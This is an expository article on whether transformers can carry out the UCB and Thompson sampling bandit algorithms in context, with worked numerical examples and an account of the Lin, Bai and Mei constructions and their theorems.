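# Can transformers run UCB and Thompson sampling in context? Constructions, training and evidence

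## Bandits, UCB, Thompson sampling and what it means for a transformer to implement them

In in-context reinforcement learning, a neural network learns a decision task while its weights stay fixed. The network, usually a transformer (the architecture behind current large language models), receives a history of its own past actions and their rewards, and outputs the next action. The history grows with every round, so later choices can draw on more evidence. Researchers want to know which learning procedure, if any, such a network carries out. For tasks that call for exploration, the two usual candidates are upper confidence bounds (UCB) and Thompson sampling. Both have proven limits on how much reward they lose while learning, and a network that reproduced either one closely enough would share that algorithm's limits.

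In-context learning is the broader term for any change in a model's behaviour that comes from its input, with the weights unchanged. As Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, most research on it concerns prediction from labelled examples. The model's predictions don't affect which examples it sees, whereas in reinforcement learning its actions determine which rewards enter the history. A bad early choice can therefore keep the model from collecting the evidence that would correct that choice.

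### The bandit problem

The simplest task with this difficulty is the multi-armed bandit. A K-armed bandit has K actions, called arms. Each pull of arm i gives a random reward between 0 and 1, independent of other pulls, with a constant mean μ_i unknown to the player. In every round the player pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. In the common Bernoulli version, each pull either wins (reward 1) or loses (reward 0), so μ_i is the arm's win rate. A policy is a rule that picks the next arm based on the history of pulls and rewards.

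Regret measures how much a policy loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. Write μ* for the highest mean, Δ_i = μ* − μ_i for the gap between the best arm and arm i, and N_i(n) for the number of times the policy pulls arm i in the first n rounds. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define the regret after n rounds as

R(n) = n μ* − Σ_i μ_i E[N_i(n)] = Σ_i Δ_i E[N_i(n)],

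where E stands for the average over all the randomness. With win rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a policy that gives 30 of its first 100 pulls to the worse arm has lost six wins on average. If it goes on pulling the worse arm at that rate, regret grows in proportion to n. Much slower growth is possible, but only down to a limit: Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n.

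The greedy rule pulls every arm once and from then on takes the arm with the best average so far. It can permanently settle on a worse arm. Suppose the better of two arms loses on its first pull and the worse one wins. The better arm now has an average of 0, and the worse arm's average can never drop to 0 because it includes a win, so the greedy rule never returns to the better arm. With win rates of 0.6 and 0.4, this happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of runs. Extra pulls at the start make the failure rarer but do not remove it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated a five-armed bandit with a gap of 0.2, and in 48% of 1,000 runs the greedy rule never pulled the best arm in the second half of 100 rounds. The same failure occurred in 2% of runs with their version of UCB and 1% with their version of Thompson sampling.

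Random pulls at a fixed rate prevent the lock-in, but they keep wasting rounds on arms the data have already ruled out, so regret still grows linearly. UCB and Thompson sampling both direct exploration towards the arms that might still be best.

### UCB1 and Thompson sampling

UCB1 is the version of UCB that Auer and colleagues analysed. It pulls each arm once and then always takes the arm with the highest index

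x̄_i + √(2 ln t / N_i),

where x̄_i is the arm's average reward so far, N_i its number of pulls and t the number of pulls of all arms together. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides, writes the rule in this form and traces it to work by Agrawal in 1995. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an arm collects pulls, and it creeps up for an arm that the policy neglects, so no arm drops out permanently.

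The square root comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random rewards strays from its true mean. For an arm with N pulls, the chance that the average falls short of the mean by more than √(2 ln t / N) is at most t⁻⁴. The index is therefore very probably an upper limit on the arm's true value. The same inequality caps the waste. Once a worse arm has had 8 ln n / Δ_i² pulls, its bonus is down to half the gap, and it can outrank the best arm only if one of the two averages has strayed further than its bonus, which is rare. From this Auer and colleagues derive a bound that holds after any number n of pulls:

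R(n) ≤ 8 Σ (ln n / Δ_i) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_j,

with the first sum over the worse arms only. So UCB1 attains logarithmic growth, though the constant is generous: for two arms with a gap of 0.2, the proof allows about 1,850 pulls of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds.

Practical versions often explore less. Krishnamurthy and colleagues replace the bonus with √(1/N_i), a heuristic that has performed well empirically. "UCB" is a family of rules, so a claim that a network computes UCB needs to specify the bonus. LinUCB, another member of the family, handles rewards that are linear in known features of the actions.

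Thompson sampling explores by random sampling, whereas UCB1 follows a fixed rule. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments. It starts with a prior distribution over each arm's unknown win rate and updates it by Bayes' rule. The Beta distribution is the convenient choice when rewards are wins and losses. Beta(α, β) has mean α/(α + β) and becomes narrower as α + β grows; Beta(1, 1) is uniform between 0 and 1. A win adds 1 to the arm's α, and a loss adds 1 to its β. In each round, the algorithm draws one win rate per arm from the current distributions and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Each draw is a plausible win rate, not a simulated win or loss, which is a common misreading that Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) warn against in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*.

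Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the probability, given the history, that the arm is the best. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three arms. The first two have 1,000 pulls each, with 600 and 400 wins, and the third has five pulls and two wins. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have the same average, but the third has so few pulls that it could still be the best, whereas it is almost certain after 1,000 pulls that the second is not.

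### A history of fourteen pulls

The rules choose arms differently in a small example. After 14 pulls of a two-armed bandit, arm A has won 6 times in 10 and arm B has won 2 times in 4.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins / pulls | 6 / 10 | 2 / 4 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| UCB1 bonus, √(2 ln 14 / N) | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| UCB1 index | 1.33 | 1.65 |
| Posterior from a uniform prior | Beta(7, 5) | Beta(3, 3) |
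| Probability of a pull under Thompson sampling | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The greedy rule picks A. UCB1 picks B because B's larger bonus outweighs its lower average. (Both indices exceed 1, the highest possible reward, but only their order matters.) Thompson sampling picks B a little more than a third of the time and A otherwise.

Each of the three rules can be computed from four numbers, the pulls and wins of each arm, without the full list of 14 events. The order of the pulls doesn't matter. These four counts are a sufficient statistic, which means they contain all the information the history gives about the unknown win rates. A network that receives the raw list has to compute these counts itself, or do something equivalent.

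### The parts of a transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of vectors called tokens. For a bandit, each token can encode the arm and reward of one past pull. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) alternates tokens for the available actions with tokens for the chosen action and its reward, and includes the round number in every token.

Attention moves information between tokens. The network multiplies each token by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. In the 14-pull history, suppose the values are the rewards. If the last token's query scores very high against tokens for arm A and very low against tokens for arm B, attention returns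 6/10, the average reward of A. The number of pulls can't be recovered from this average, but UCB1's bonus depends on it, so a network that computes UCB1 must obtain the counts in another way. For technical reasons, Lin and colleagues use a variant of attention that replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and divides by the token's position in the sequence. The resulting weights need not add up to 1.

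Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel and adds their results to each token's vector. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each token separately by multiplying its vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix. Depth is the number of layers. Width covers the length of the token vectors, the number of heads and the number of hidden units in the MLP. Layers run one after another, so a procedure whose steps build on each other usually needs more depth. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives constructions in which one step of an iterative method for linear regression takes a constant number of layers, and n steps take n times as many.

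At the end, the network converts the last token's vector into one score per arm, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The network is deterministic, so the same history always produces the same probabilities, and the only random step is when a program outside the network draws an action from them. Textbook Thompson sampling draws a win rate for each arm and compares them. The network can't make those random draws, so it has to compute the probabilities 0.63 and 0.37 directly.

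UCB1 poses the opposite problem, because it should put all its probability on B, but a softmax over finite scores never reaches a probability of 1. Lin and colleagues therefore aim at a soft version of LinUCB, which divides the indices by a small temperature τ before the softmax. Doing the same for the 14-pull history gives B a probability of 58% at τ = 1 and 96% at τ = 0.1. Always taking the most probable arm would suit UCB1 but break Thompson sampling, which would then pick A here every time, as the greedy rule does.

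### Three claims in one verb

Papers in this field say that transformers "implement" an algorithm, and the verb can carry three claims of different strength.

The weakest is that some setting of the weights, in a network of a given size, produces the algorithm's outputs exactly or to within a stated error. This is called realisability. Lin and colleagues prove for soft LinUCB that weights exist for which the log-probability of every arm, in every round up to a horizon T, differs from the algorithm's by no more than a chosen ε. Such proofs construct the weights by hand, not by training. Akyürek and colleagues are explicit about this for regression, where their constructions bound the layers and hidden units that "suffice to implement (though not necessarily learn)" an algorithm.

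A claim about behaviour goes further, saying that a trained model chooses as the algorithm would on the histories it is likely to be given. A claim about mechanism goes further still, saying that the network carries out the algorithm's steps internally. For UCB1, this means that the model computes each arm's average reward and count, computes a bonus from the counts, adds each arm's bonus to its average and compares the sums.

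A network that accurately carries out UCB1's steps will also choose as UCB1 does, and a trained network that chooses as UCB1 does is proof that suitable weights exist. The reverse implications don't hold, because training may not find suitable weights even if they exist, and a network may match UCB1's choices without carrying out its steps.

An existence proof can show that some setting of a transformer's weights computes UCB1, but not that training will reach it. Setting the coefficient that multiplies the bonus to zero gives a network of the same size that follows the greedy rule and picks A on the 14-pull history. Which algorithm training produces depends partly on capacity. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of different depths on the same kind of regression problem, and the algorithm that best described their predictions changed with depth: a single step of gradient descent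 for one layer (though the fit was poor), ridge regression for two to four layers, and ordinary least squares from about eight. The training data matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, describes in-context learning as algorithmic, with the training distribution shaping the algorithm. For bandits, the choice of training labels also matters. Algorithm Distillation trains a network to continue the learning histories of another algorithm, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict optimal actions, so the same architecture can learn different policies under the two methods.

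Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, apply this distinction to related work claiming that in-context learning is implicit gradient descent. They object that the proofs use specially chosen weights, while the claim is about the weights that ordinary language-model training produces. At the embedding size of LLaMA, an open language model from Meta, one construction they examine would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This shows that LLaMA does not contain that particular construction, but leaves open whether it reaches similar outputs with other weights.

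Showing that a model behaves like UCB or Thompson sampling is difficult, even before asking about its mechanism, because a single choice proves very little. On the 14-pull history, a model that picks B agrees with UCB1, but it agrees equally well with the √(1/N) variant, whose indices are 1.00 for B and 0.92 for A, and with a crude rule that always takes the arm with the fewest pulls. Any single action is compatible with Thompson sampling, so the comparison there has to be between probabilities. The source of the histories also matters, since a match on one kind of history may not carry over to another. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave UCB histories of 30 rounds and recorded its next choice, it took the least-pulled arm 46% of the time if the earlier pulls had been uniformly random, and 9% of the time if UCB itself had made them.

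Even a perfect match between a transformer's choices and UCB1's does not establish how the transformer computes them, because it could be using a lookup table. In a two-armed bandit with wins and losses, each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 85 histories of at most three pulls, including the empty one. A transformer can store UCB1's choice for each history in an MLP, with one hidden unit per history that activates only for that history and raises the score of the arm UCB1 would choose. This network makes the same choice as UCB1 on all 85 histories, but nothing in it corresponds to an average, a logarithm or a bonus.

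Tables of this kind soon become impractical, since there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, histories of exactly 14 pulls. But a network could first reduce the history to the number of pulls and wins for each arm and then look up the answer, which takes only 680 entries for 14 pulls. Such a network would track the same counts as UCB1 without computing its exploration bonus. A trained network might likewise carry out only some of the algorithm's steps.

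Behavioural tests can rule out particular lookup tables. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer on linear regression problems with 20 unknown weights. When they limited the training problems to 10,000 distinct weight vectors, the model still reached an error of roughly 0.001 on new problems after 40 examples, whereas the best of those 10,000 vectors would have given an error of about 0.5. This rules out recall of the training problems but doesn't identify the procedure the model used, because several methods for least squares give the same answer.

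Behaviour can refute a claim about mechanism more firmly than it can support one. UCB1 and Thompson sampling don't depend on the order of past pulls, so if shuffling the 14 pulls changes a model's probabilities, the model is not running either algorithm exactly. Shen and colleagues used the same argument on gradient descent, which doesn't depend on the order of its examples because it averages over them. When they gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed.

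Positive evidence for a mechanism has to come from inside the network. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) reports that training small attention-only transformers produces weights that match the paper's hand-built construction, which is about as direct as such evidence gets. In larger networks, researchers usually rely on probes, small models trained to predict a given quantity from the network's activations. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on their regression transformers and recovered two quantities that textbook methods compute on the way to an answer, one around layer 7 and the other around layer 12. The probes had to be nonlinear, whereas the hand-built versions store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could read. The trained network therefore appears to store the right intermediate results in a different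 format, but a probe alone cannot establish that later layers use them.

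## How a transformer can compute UCB

With a fixed set of arms, a transformer can compute UCB1 by using attention to total each arm's pulls and rewards, and an MLP to turn those totals into an average reward and an exploration bonus. LinUCB is harder because its actions have features, so a reward for one action is also evidence about the others, and the network has to solve a regression problem. Lin and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this by carrying out one step of an optimisation method in each layer.

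### Counting and dividing

Suppose that each past pull fills one token with two numbers per arm. The first is 1 for the pulled arm and 0 for the others; the second is the reward for the pulled arm and 0 for the others. With two arms, and the pull entries ahead of the reward entries, a win on A is (1, 0, 1, 0), a loss on A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a win on B is (0, 1, 0, 1). An attention head whose scores are all equal gives each of 14 such tokens a weight of 1/14. For the history with 6 wins in 10 pulls of A and 2 wins in 4 pulls of B, it returns the plain average

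(10/14, 4/14, 6/14, 2/14) ≈ (0.71, 0.29, 0.43, 0.14).

Uniform attention over t pulls returns N_k/t and S_k/t for each arm k, where N_k is the number of times arm k was pulled and S_k is the sum of its rewards. If each token stores the reward only once, as a number r beside the 0-or-1 pull entries e_k, an earlier MLP can compute each arm's reward entry as ReLU(r + e_k − 1). This equals r for the pulled arm and 0 for every other arm, because r is at most 1.

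*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) proves that the same totals are enough for Thompson sampling, both with win-or-loss rewards and with Gaussian rewards of known variance.

The average hides the length of the history, since 14 pulls and 1,400 pulls in the same proportions give the same output. The network therefore has to take t from the position information in its tokens. Writing n for N/t and s for S/t, UCB1's index for an arm is

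s/n + √(2 ln t / (t n)),

which for arm B gives 0.143/0.286 + √(0.377/0.286) ≈ 0.50 + 1.15 = 1.65, the same index as before. A network can also recover whole counts instead of fractions. *Transformers as Game Players* (2024), which adapts the proofs of Lin and colleagues to games, does this for visits to a state. Two attention layers with at most three heads bring each state, action and reward together in one token, and two more layers with a constant number of heads compute how often the current state has occurred.

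The MLP now has to divide and take a square root. A ReLU MLP can do neither exactly over a continuous range, because its output is piecewise linear and each hidden unit adds only one kink. It can still reproduce 1/√N exactly at the whole numbers with one hidden unit per possible count, and an approximation needs far fewer because the curve is nearly straight at large N. The average s/n is harder because it depends on two quantities. A second kind of attention head can avoid this division by concentrating on a single arm and returning S/N directly.

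Both routes are least reliable for arms with few pulls. At t = 14, the UCB1 bonus drops from 2.30 to 1.62 between an arm's first and second pulls, but only from 0.73 to 0.69 between its tenth and eleventh. At t = 10,000, a second pull raises N/t by only 0.0001 but lowers the bonus from 4.29 to 3.03, so an error of 0.0001 in the attention average has the same effect as an extra pull. The concentrated head has a similar problem because softmax weights never reach zero. Suppose B has one pull in 10,000 and its token scores 10 higher than each A token. B's token then gets about 22,000 times the weight of any one A token, but the 9,999 A tokens together still receive 31% of the total weight. These errors matter particularly for UCB because it explores mostly by returning to arms with few pulls.

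An arm with no pulls has no average, so UCB1 starts by pulling every arm once. The network can do the same by adding a large constant times ReLU(1 − N) to each arm's index. This term is positive when N = 0 and zero after the first pull.

### LinUCB

In a stochastic linear bandit, each action is a vector a of d known features. Its reward is ⟨a, w*⟩ plus noise, where w* is a vector of d unknown weights and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. In round t the player chooses one of K actions, a_{t,1} to a_{t,K}, and this set may change between rounds.

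LinUCB first estimates w* by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on long weight vectors:

ŵ_t = argmin_w { Σ_{j<t} (r_j − ⟨a_j, w⟩)² + λ‖w‖² } = G_t⁻¹ Σ_{j<t} r_j a_j,

where G_t = λI + Σ_{j<t} a_j a_jᵀ.

The d × d matrix G_t records how much evidence the past actions supply in each direction of feature space. LinUCB then takes the action with the highest index

v_{t,k} = ⟨a_{t,k}, ŵ_t⟩ + α √(a_{t,k}ᵀ G_t⁻¹ a_{t,k}).

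The first term is the predicted reward. The square root, or width, is large for actions that point in directions with little evidence. Equivalently, the index is the highest reward that any weight vector w in the ellipsoid (w − ŵ_t)ᵀ G_t (w − ŵ_t) ≤ α², centered on the estimate ŵ_t, predicts for action k.

The factor α sets the size of the ellipsoid. Lin and colleagues use

α = √λ B_w + σ √(2 ln(1/δ) + d ln((dλ + T B_a²)/(dλ))), with δ = 1/(2 B_a B_w T),

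where T is the number of rounds, B_w limits the length of w*, B_a limits the length of the actions and σ limits the noise. With this choice, w* lies inside the ellipsoid in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ, so the index really is an upper confidence bound. As with UCB1, practice is less cautious than theory. The main linear experiment in the paper has five features, 200 rounds and noise with standard deviation 1.5. Putting its settings into the formula gives an α of about 12, whereas the authors run LinUCB with α = 2.

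The K-armed bandit is the special case in which the features only name the arm. Arm A becomes (1, 0) and arm B becomes (0, 1), which are called one-hot vectors, and w* is the list of win rates. Each product a_j a_jᵀ then adds 1 to a single diagonal entry of G_t, so G_t is a diagonal matrix with entries N_k + λ. Inverting it takes K ordinary divisions, and the index becomes

S_k/(N_k + λ) + α/√(N_k + λ).

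This is a count-based UCB rule. The penalty pulls the averages slightly towards zero, and the bonus does not grow with ln t as UCB1's does. Setting λ = 0 and α = 1 gives the average plus √(1/N), the version Lin and colleagues use for Bernoulli bandits.

With other kinds of features, actions share evidence. Suppose λ = 1 and α = 2, and after the 14 pulls we add a third action (0.5, 0.5) that the player has never tried. UCB1 would have to pull it next. LinUCB uses the results for A and B to predict a reward of 0.47 for the new action, with a width of 0.27, which is smaller than the width for either A or B. The resulting index of 1.01 is lower than the other two, so LinUCB does not pull the new action next.

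### Soft LinUCB and its temperature

Soft LinUCB picks action k with probability proportional to exp(v_{t,k}/τ), where τ is a temperature. As τ approaches zero, it reduces to LinUCB, which always picks the action with the highest index v_{t,k}. The numbers below are for the 14-pull history with λ = 1 and α = 2.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge estimate, S/(N + 1) | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Width, 1/√(N + 1) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
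| LinUCB index | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Probability at τ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Probability at τ = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Probability at τ = 0.01 | 0.0000005 | almost 1 |

Lin and colleagues use soft LinUCB as their target because it makes supervised training easier to analyse. Training maximises the log-probability that the network gives to each labelled action, and their proofs measure error on the same log scale. On that scale, any network with a softmax output is infinitely far from ordinary LinUCB, which gives every action but one a probability of zero. Ordinary LinUCB is also harder to approximate when two indices are nearly tied. If they differ by a millionth, an error of that size in the network can reverse LinUCB's choice. The same error barely changes the probabilities of soft LinUCB unless τ is similarly tiny.

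Soft LinUCB sometimes picks an action that LinUCB would reject, which can add regret. An action whose index is g below the top is exp(−g/τ) times as likely to be picked as the top action, so the added regret shrinks quickly as τ falls. Lin and colleagues show that a τ of order 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor, is small enough to give soft LinUCB regret of order d√T ln T, in line with the standard analysis of LinUCB.

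### What the theorem says

For a horizon T, a temperature τ and an error ε, Theorem 8 of Lin and colleagues guarantees that, with suitable weights,

|ln p_soft LinUCB(a_{t,k} | history) − ln p_network(a_{t,k} | history)| ≤ ε

for every round t up to T and every action k. The error is relative. With ε = 0.01, each probability is right to within about 1% of its own value, including the probability of 0.0000005 for arm A at τ = 0.01. The guarantee holds for every history within the assumed bounds, however unlikely.

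The network has the following size, where Õ hides logarithmic factors and constants that depend on λ and on the bounds for actions, weights and noise:

- token vectors of length D at most O(dK);
- L = Õ(√T) layers;
- at most 4K attention heads per layer;
- Õ(d + K√(Td/(τε))) hidden units in an MLP layer.

### How the construction works

Each round t has two tokens. The token at position 2t − 1 lists the features of all K available actions, and the token at position 2t holds the chosen action and its reward. Every token also contains its position i, the square i², the constant 1 and a block of zeros that later layers use as scratch space. The list of actions takes up dK numbers and the scratch space a small multiple of that, which explains the bound on D. The network computes its choice for round t at position 2t − 1. After the 14-pull history, it computes the next choice at position 29 and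 can use the 28 earlier tokens. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a single pass during training computes the choices for all rounds without leaking later rewards into earlier choices.

The network then has to find the ridge estimate ŵ_t. This estimate minimizes the ridge regression loss, so the network can approximate it by gradient descent, using the inner products and weighted sums that attention computes. This avoids matrix inversion, which no attention or MLP layer performs.

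This idea comes from work on in-context regression. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues began that work with trained transformers, and Akyürek and colleagues continued it with hand-built solvers. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that one layer of linear attention can perform one gradient step on a squared loss. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the one-layer step to a broad class of convex losses and added explicit error bounds. Their network for ridge regression has at most three heads per layer, and its depth grows in proportion to the condition number κ, the ratio between the steepest and the flattest curvature of the loss. Small errors in each layer of a stacked construction can grow exponentially with depth, but they show that for gradient descent on convex losses the errors only add up.

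Lin and colleagues adapt this step to the history of a bandit. The odd token stores a current estimate w, which starts at zero. In the first attention head, the token's query is (w, 1) and the key of a past pull is (a_j, −r_j), so their inner product is

⟨a_j, w⟩ − r_j,

the amount by which the current estimate overpredicts that pull's reward. The value is −η a_j, where η is the step size. Adding up score times value over all pulls moves w against the gradient of the squared error. ReLU attention would drop the pulls with a negative score, so a second head repeats the calculation with the signs of the score and the value reversed. The two heads together restore the full error, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

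A third head applies the ridge penalty, for which each token needs only its own w. When the token at position i is computing, the head's score for the token at position j is 1 + j − i. This is 1 at j = i and zero or negative at every earlier position, so the ReLU removes every token except token i. The attention layer divides the sum by i, which rescales the loss without moving its minimum. One attention layer therefore performs one step of gradient descent.

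On the 14-pull history with λ = 1, the step size is 1/2 and the position is 29. The first layer moves the estimate from (0, 0) to (6/58, 2/58), or about (0.10, 0.03), and later layers bring it toward (0.55, 0.40). Each further layer removes 11/58, or 19%, of the remaining error for A, but only 5/58, or 9%, for B. Both estimates are within 0.01 of their limits after 41 layers. B converges more slowly because it has fewer pulls, which makes its part of the loss flatter. The shortage of data that made division delicate in the counting network therefore requires extra layers here.

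This gets worse as the history grows, because a direction that the actions have hardly explored has a curvature of about λ/(2t − 1), while the step size must be small enough for the steepest direction. The condition number can therefore reach 2T(B_a² + λ)/λ, so plain gradient descent needs a number of layers proportional to T, up to a logarithmic factor.

Lin and colleagues reduce this to √T with Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent. Each step starts from the current estimate, moves further in the direction of the last move by a fraction (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) of its length, and computes the gradient at the resulting point. The number of steps then grows with √κ instead of κ. The three attention heads compute the gradient at the extrapolated point, a fourth head carries over the difference between that point and the old estimate, and the MLP prepares the next extrapolation. In the example,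 about 18 layers are enough instead of 41.

The width term needs the vector G_t⁻¹a_{t,k} for each of the K actions. This vector minimizes another loss, ½xᵀG_t x − ⟨x, a_{t,k}⟩, so the network uses the same method in a further Õ(√T) layers. It solves the K problems in parallel with four heads each, which gives the bound of 4K heads. This stage doesn't use the rewards, since the width depends only on which actions the player took.

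Two more layers compute the index. In the first, attention heads form the inner products ⟨ŵ_t, a_{t,k}⟩ and ⟨a_{t,k}, G_t⁻¹a_{t,k}⟩. The vectors they need are all in the same token, so each head uses position terms with a large coefficient to push the scores of earlier tokens below zero. The MLP then approximates the square root of the second inner product with a piecewise linear function. The square root is steepest near zero, which corresponds to actions with plenty of evidence, whereas 1/√N is steepest for actions with little evidence. The argument of the square root can be as small as order 1/T, and the MLP needs on the order of √(T/ε′) segments per action for an accuracy of ε′. This step accounts for most of the hidden units in the theorem. The second layer multiplies the root by α, adds the predicted reward and divides by τ. The network's output softmax turns the K results into probabilities.

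The last step is to bound the total error. Dividing by τ multiplies every earlier error by 1/τ, so the estimate and the widths must be more accurate at low temperatures. The depth needed for this grows slowly, because each extra layer of gradient steps shrinks the error by a constant factor, but the MLP grows faster, because its number of segments grows with 1/√(τε). The proof keeps the error of each scaled index v_{t,k}/τ below ε/2. The logarithm of a softmax changes by at most twice the largest change in its inputs, which gives the theorem's bound of ε.

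### What the assumptions contribute

The same weights have to work for every history, so the step size can't depend on the data. The upper bound B_a on action length limits the curvature of the loss, so a fixed step size of η = 1/(B_a² + λ) is always small enough. The proof also needs a lower bound on action length. Without it, the width of a very short action could be arbitrarily close to zero, where no fixed number of straight segments approximates the square root accurately.

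The noise is bounded and the unknown weights are bounded by B_w, which limits the rewards and therefore the norm of the ridge estimate. Gradient descent starts at zero, so this also limits how far it must move, and the number of layers grows only logarithmically with that distance. The same limit determines how large the position coefficients must be to suppress earlier tokens in the last stage.

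ReLU attention makes the steps exact because it can give a token zero weight and because paired heads can recover negative errors. Softmax weights are always positive and sum to 1, so the same matrices would not carry out the same steps with softmax. Lin and colleagues expect both kinds of attention to perform well in practice, and Bai and colleagues think their approximation results could extend to softmax, but neither paper's main construction uses softmax.

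The construction also works for the K-armed bandit, because one-hot actions have length 1 and win-or-lose rewards have bounded noise, but it uses more layers than necessary. G_t is diagonal in this case, so inverting it takes only independent divisions, and the counting network can do these in a fixed number of layers for any horizon if its MLPs are wide enough. The extra layers of gradient steps are useful when features overlap and G_t has to be inverted as a whole. The proof shows that about √T layers are enough for this, but not that a shallower network would fail.

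## How a transformer can compute Thompson sampling

To run Thompson sampling without making random draws itself, a transformer has to output the probability that each arm would have the highest draw. Lin and colleagues prove, under two extra assumptions, that a transformer can do this for linear bandits. Other researchers use a network only to predict rewards, and ordinary code turns the predictions into samples and picks the arm.

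### Probabilities in place of draws

In the 14-pull history, a draw from B's posterior exceeds a draw from A's with probability 19/52, or about 0.37. A program that pulls B with that probability therefore follows the same rule as one that draws both win rates and compares them. This holds for whole runs as well as single rounds, because Thompson sampling makes fresh draws in every round and those draws depend on the past only through the history, so it is impossible to tell the two programs apart from the actions and rewards alone.

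The network has to compute an integral, whereas the textbook algorithm only draws samples. The 0.37 is the integral, over all possible win rates x, of B's posterior density at x times the probability that A's win rate is below x. A lookup table of counts would be enough for win-or-loss arms, but no finite table covers linear bandits, because their features are real-valued.

### From the posterior to arm probabilities

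Lin and colleagues assume a Gaussian prior, in which each of the d unknown weights has mean 0 and variance q, and Gaussian noise with variance r. The posterior is then also Gaussian, with mean ŵ_t and covariance r G_t⁻¹. Thompson sampling therefore uses the same ridge estimate ŵ_t and evidence matrix G_t as LinUCB, with the penalty λ set to r/q.

A draw from the posterior has the form ŵ_t + √r G_t^(−1/2) z, where z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. Under this draw, the reward of action a_k is

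y_k + ⟨x_k, z⟩, with y_k = ⟨ŵ_t, a_k⟩ and x_k = √r G_t^(−1/2) a_k.

The network computes the vectors x_k and the numbers y_k. It then uses them, without ever drawing z, to compute the probability over all possible z that action k has the highest value.

For the 14 pulls, let a win count as +0.5 and a loss as −0.5, and let both variances be 0.25, so that λ = 1. The predicted rewards are 1/11 ≈ 0.09 for A and 0 for B, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.22. The difference between the two draws has mean 0.09 and standard deviation 0.27, so B has the higher draw with probability 0.37. The Gaussian model and the Beta posteriors give the same probability to two decimals.

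The construction finds ŵ_t by accelerated gradient descent, one step per layer, as it does for LinUCB. The new difficulty is the square root of a matrix, which no attention or MLP layer computes directly. Lin and colleagues use a Padé approximation, which replaces the square root with a sum of fractions. For ordinary numbers it is

√(1 + u) ≈ 1 + Σ_{j=1}^m c_j u / (1 + b_j u),

where c_j = (2/(2m + 1)) sin²(jπ/(2m + 1)) and b_j = cos²(jπ/(2m + 1)).

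With a single term, the approximation to √(1 + u) is 1 + (u/2)/(1 + u/4). In the example, G_t is diagonal with entries 11 and 5. If we write √x as 3√(1 + u), with u = x/9 − 1, the formula gives 3.316 for √11 (the true value is 3.317) and 2.25 for √5 (the true value is 2.236). But it gives 8.8 for √1000, which is 31.6. The entries of G_t grow with the number of pulls, so a long history needs more terms.

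For a matrix, u becomes (G_t − μI)/μ, where μ is a fixed number in the middle of the range, and each division becomes a system of linear equations. The network solves these systems with gradient descent, which it already has. The number of terms needed for a given accuracy grows as T^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The terms don't depend on each other, so separate heads can handle them in parallel, with four heads for each term and each action, which makes the network wider but not deeper.

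This stage produces G_t^(1/2) a_k. Further gradient steps multiply it by G_t⁻¹, which gives the G_t^(−1/2) a_k in the formula for x_k. An MLP then takes all the x_k and y_k and outputs the logarithm of each action's probability. The network's final softmax turns these logarithms back into probabilities, so Thompson sampling, unlike soft LinUCB, needs no temperature.

Theorem 10 of Lin and colleagues gives the size of the whole network:

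- token vectors of length Õ(K T^(1/4) d);
- Õ(√T) layers;
- Õ(K T^(1/4)) attention heads per layer;
- Õ(K(T^(1/4) d + M₀)) hidden units in an MLP layer, where M₀ is the number of units the final step needs per action.

The factor T^(1/4) comes from the matrix square root, and a construction without the square root might avoid this factor. The arm probabilities depend only on the predicted rewards and the covariances r a_jᵀ G_t⁻¹ a_k between the arms' draws. The LinUCB network already computes the vectors G_t⁻¹ a_k, so it could compute the covariances with a few more inner products. The final MLP would then have to use the covariances instead of the vectors x_k.

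### The assumptions behind Theorem 10

The proof assumes that a suitable final MLP exists rather than constructing it. Assumption B states that a sum of M₀ ReLU units approximates the log-probability of each action on a bounded region. This assumption is mild with two actions, because the probability depends only on the difference in predicted reward divided by its standard deviation. With many actions, the probability is a high-dimensional integral with no simple formula. The log-probability is continuous under the theorem's conditions, so some finite MLP can approximate it, but Assumption B doesn't specify how large that MLP must be. The short statement of the theorem absorbs M₀ into the Õ notation, and only the formal version in the appendix includes it explicitly.

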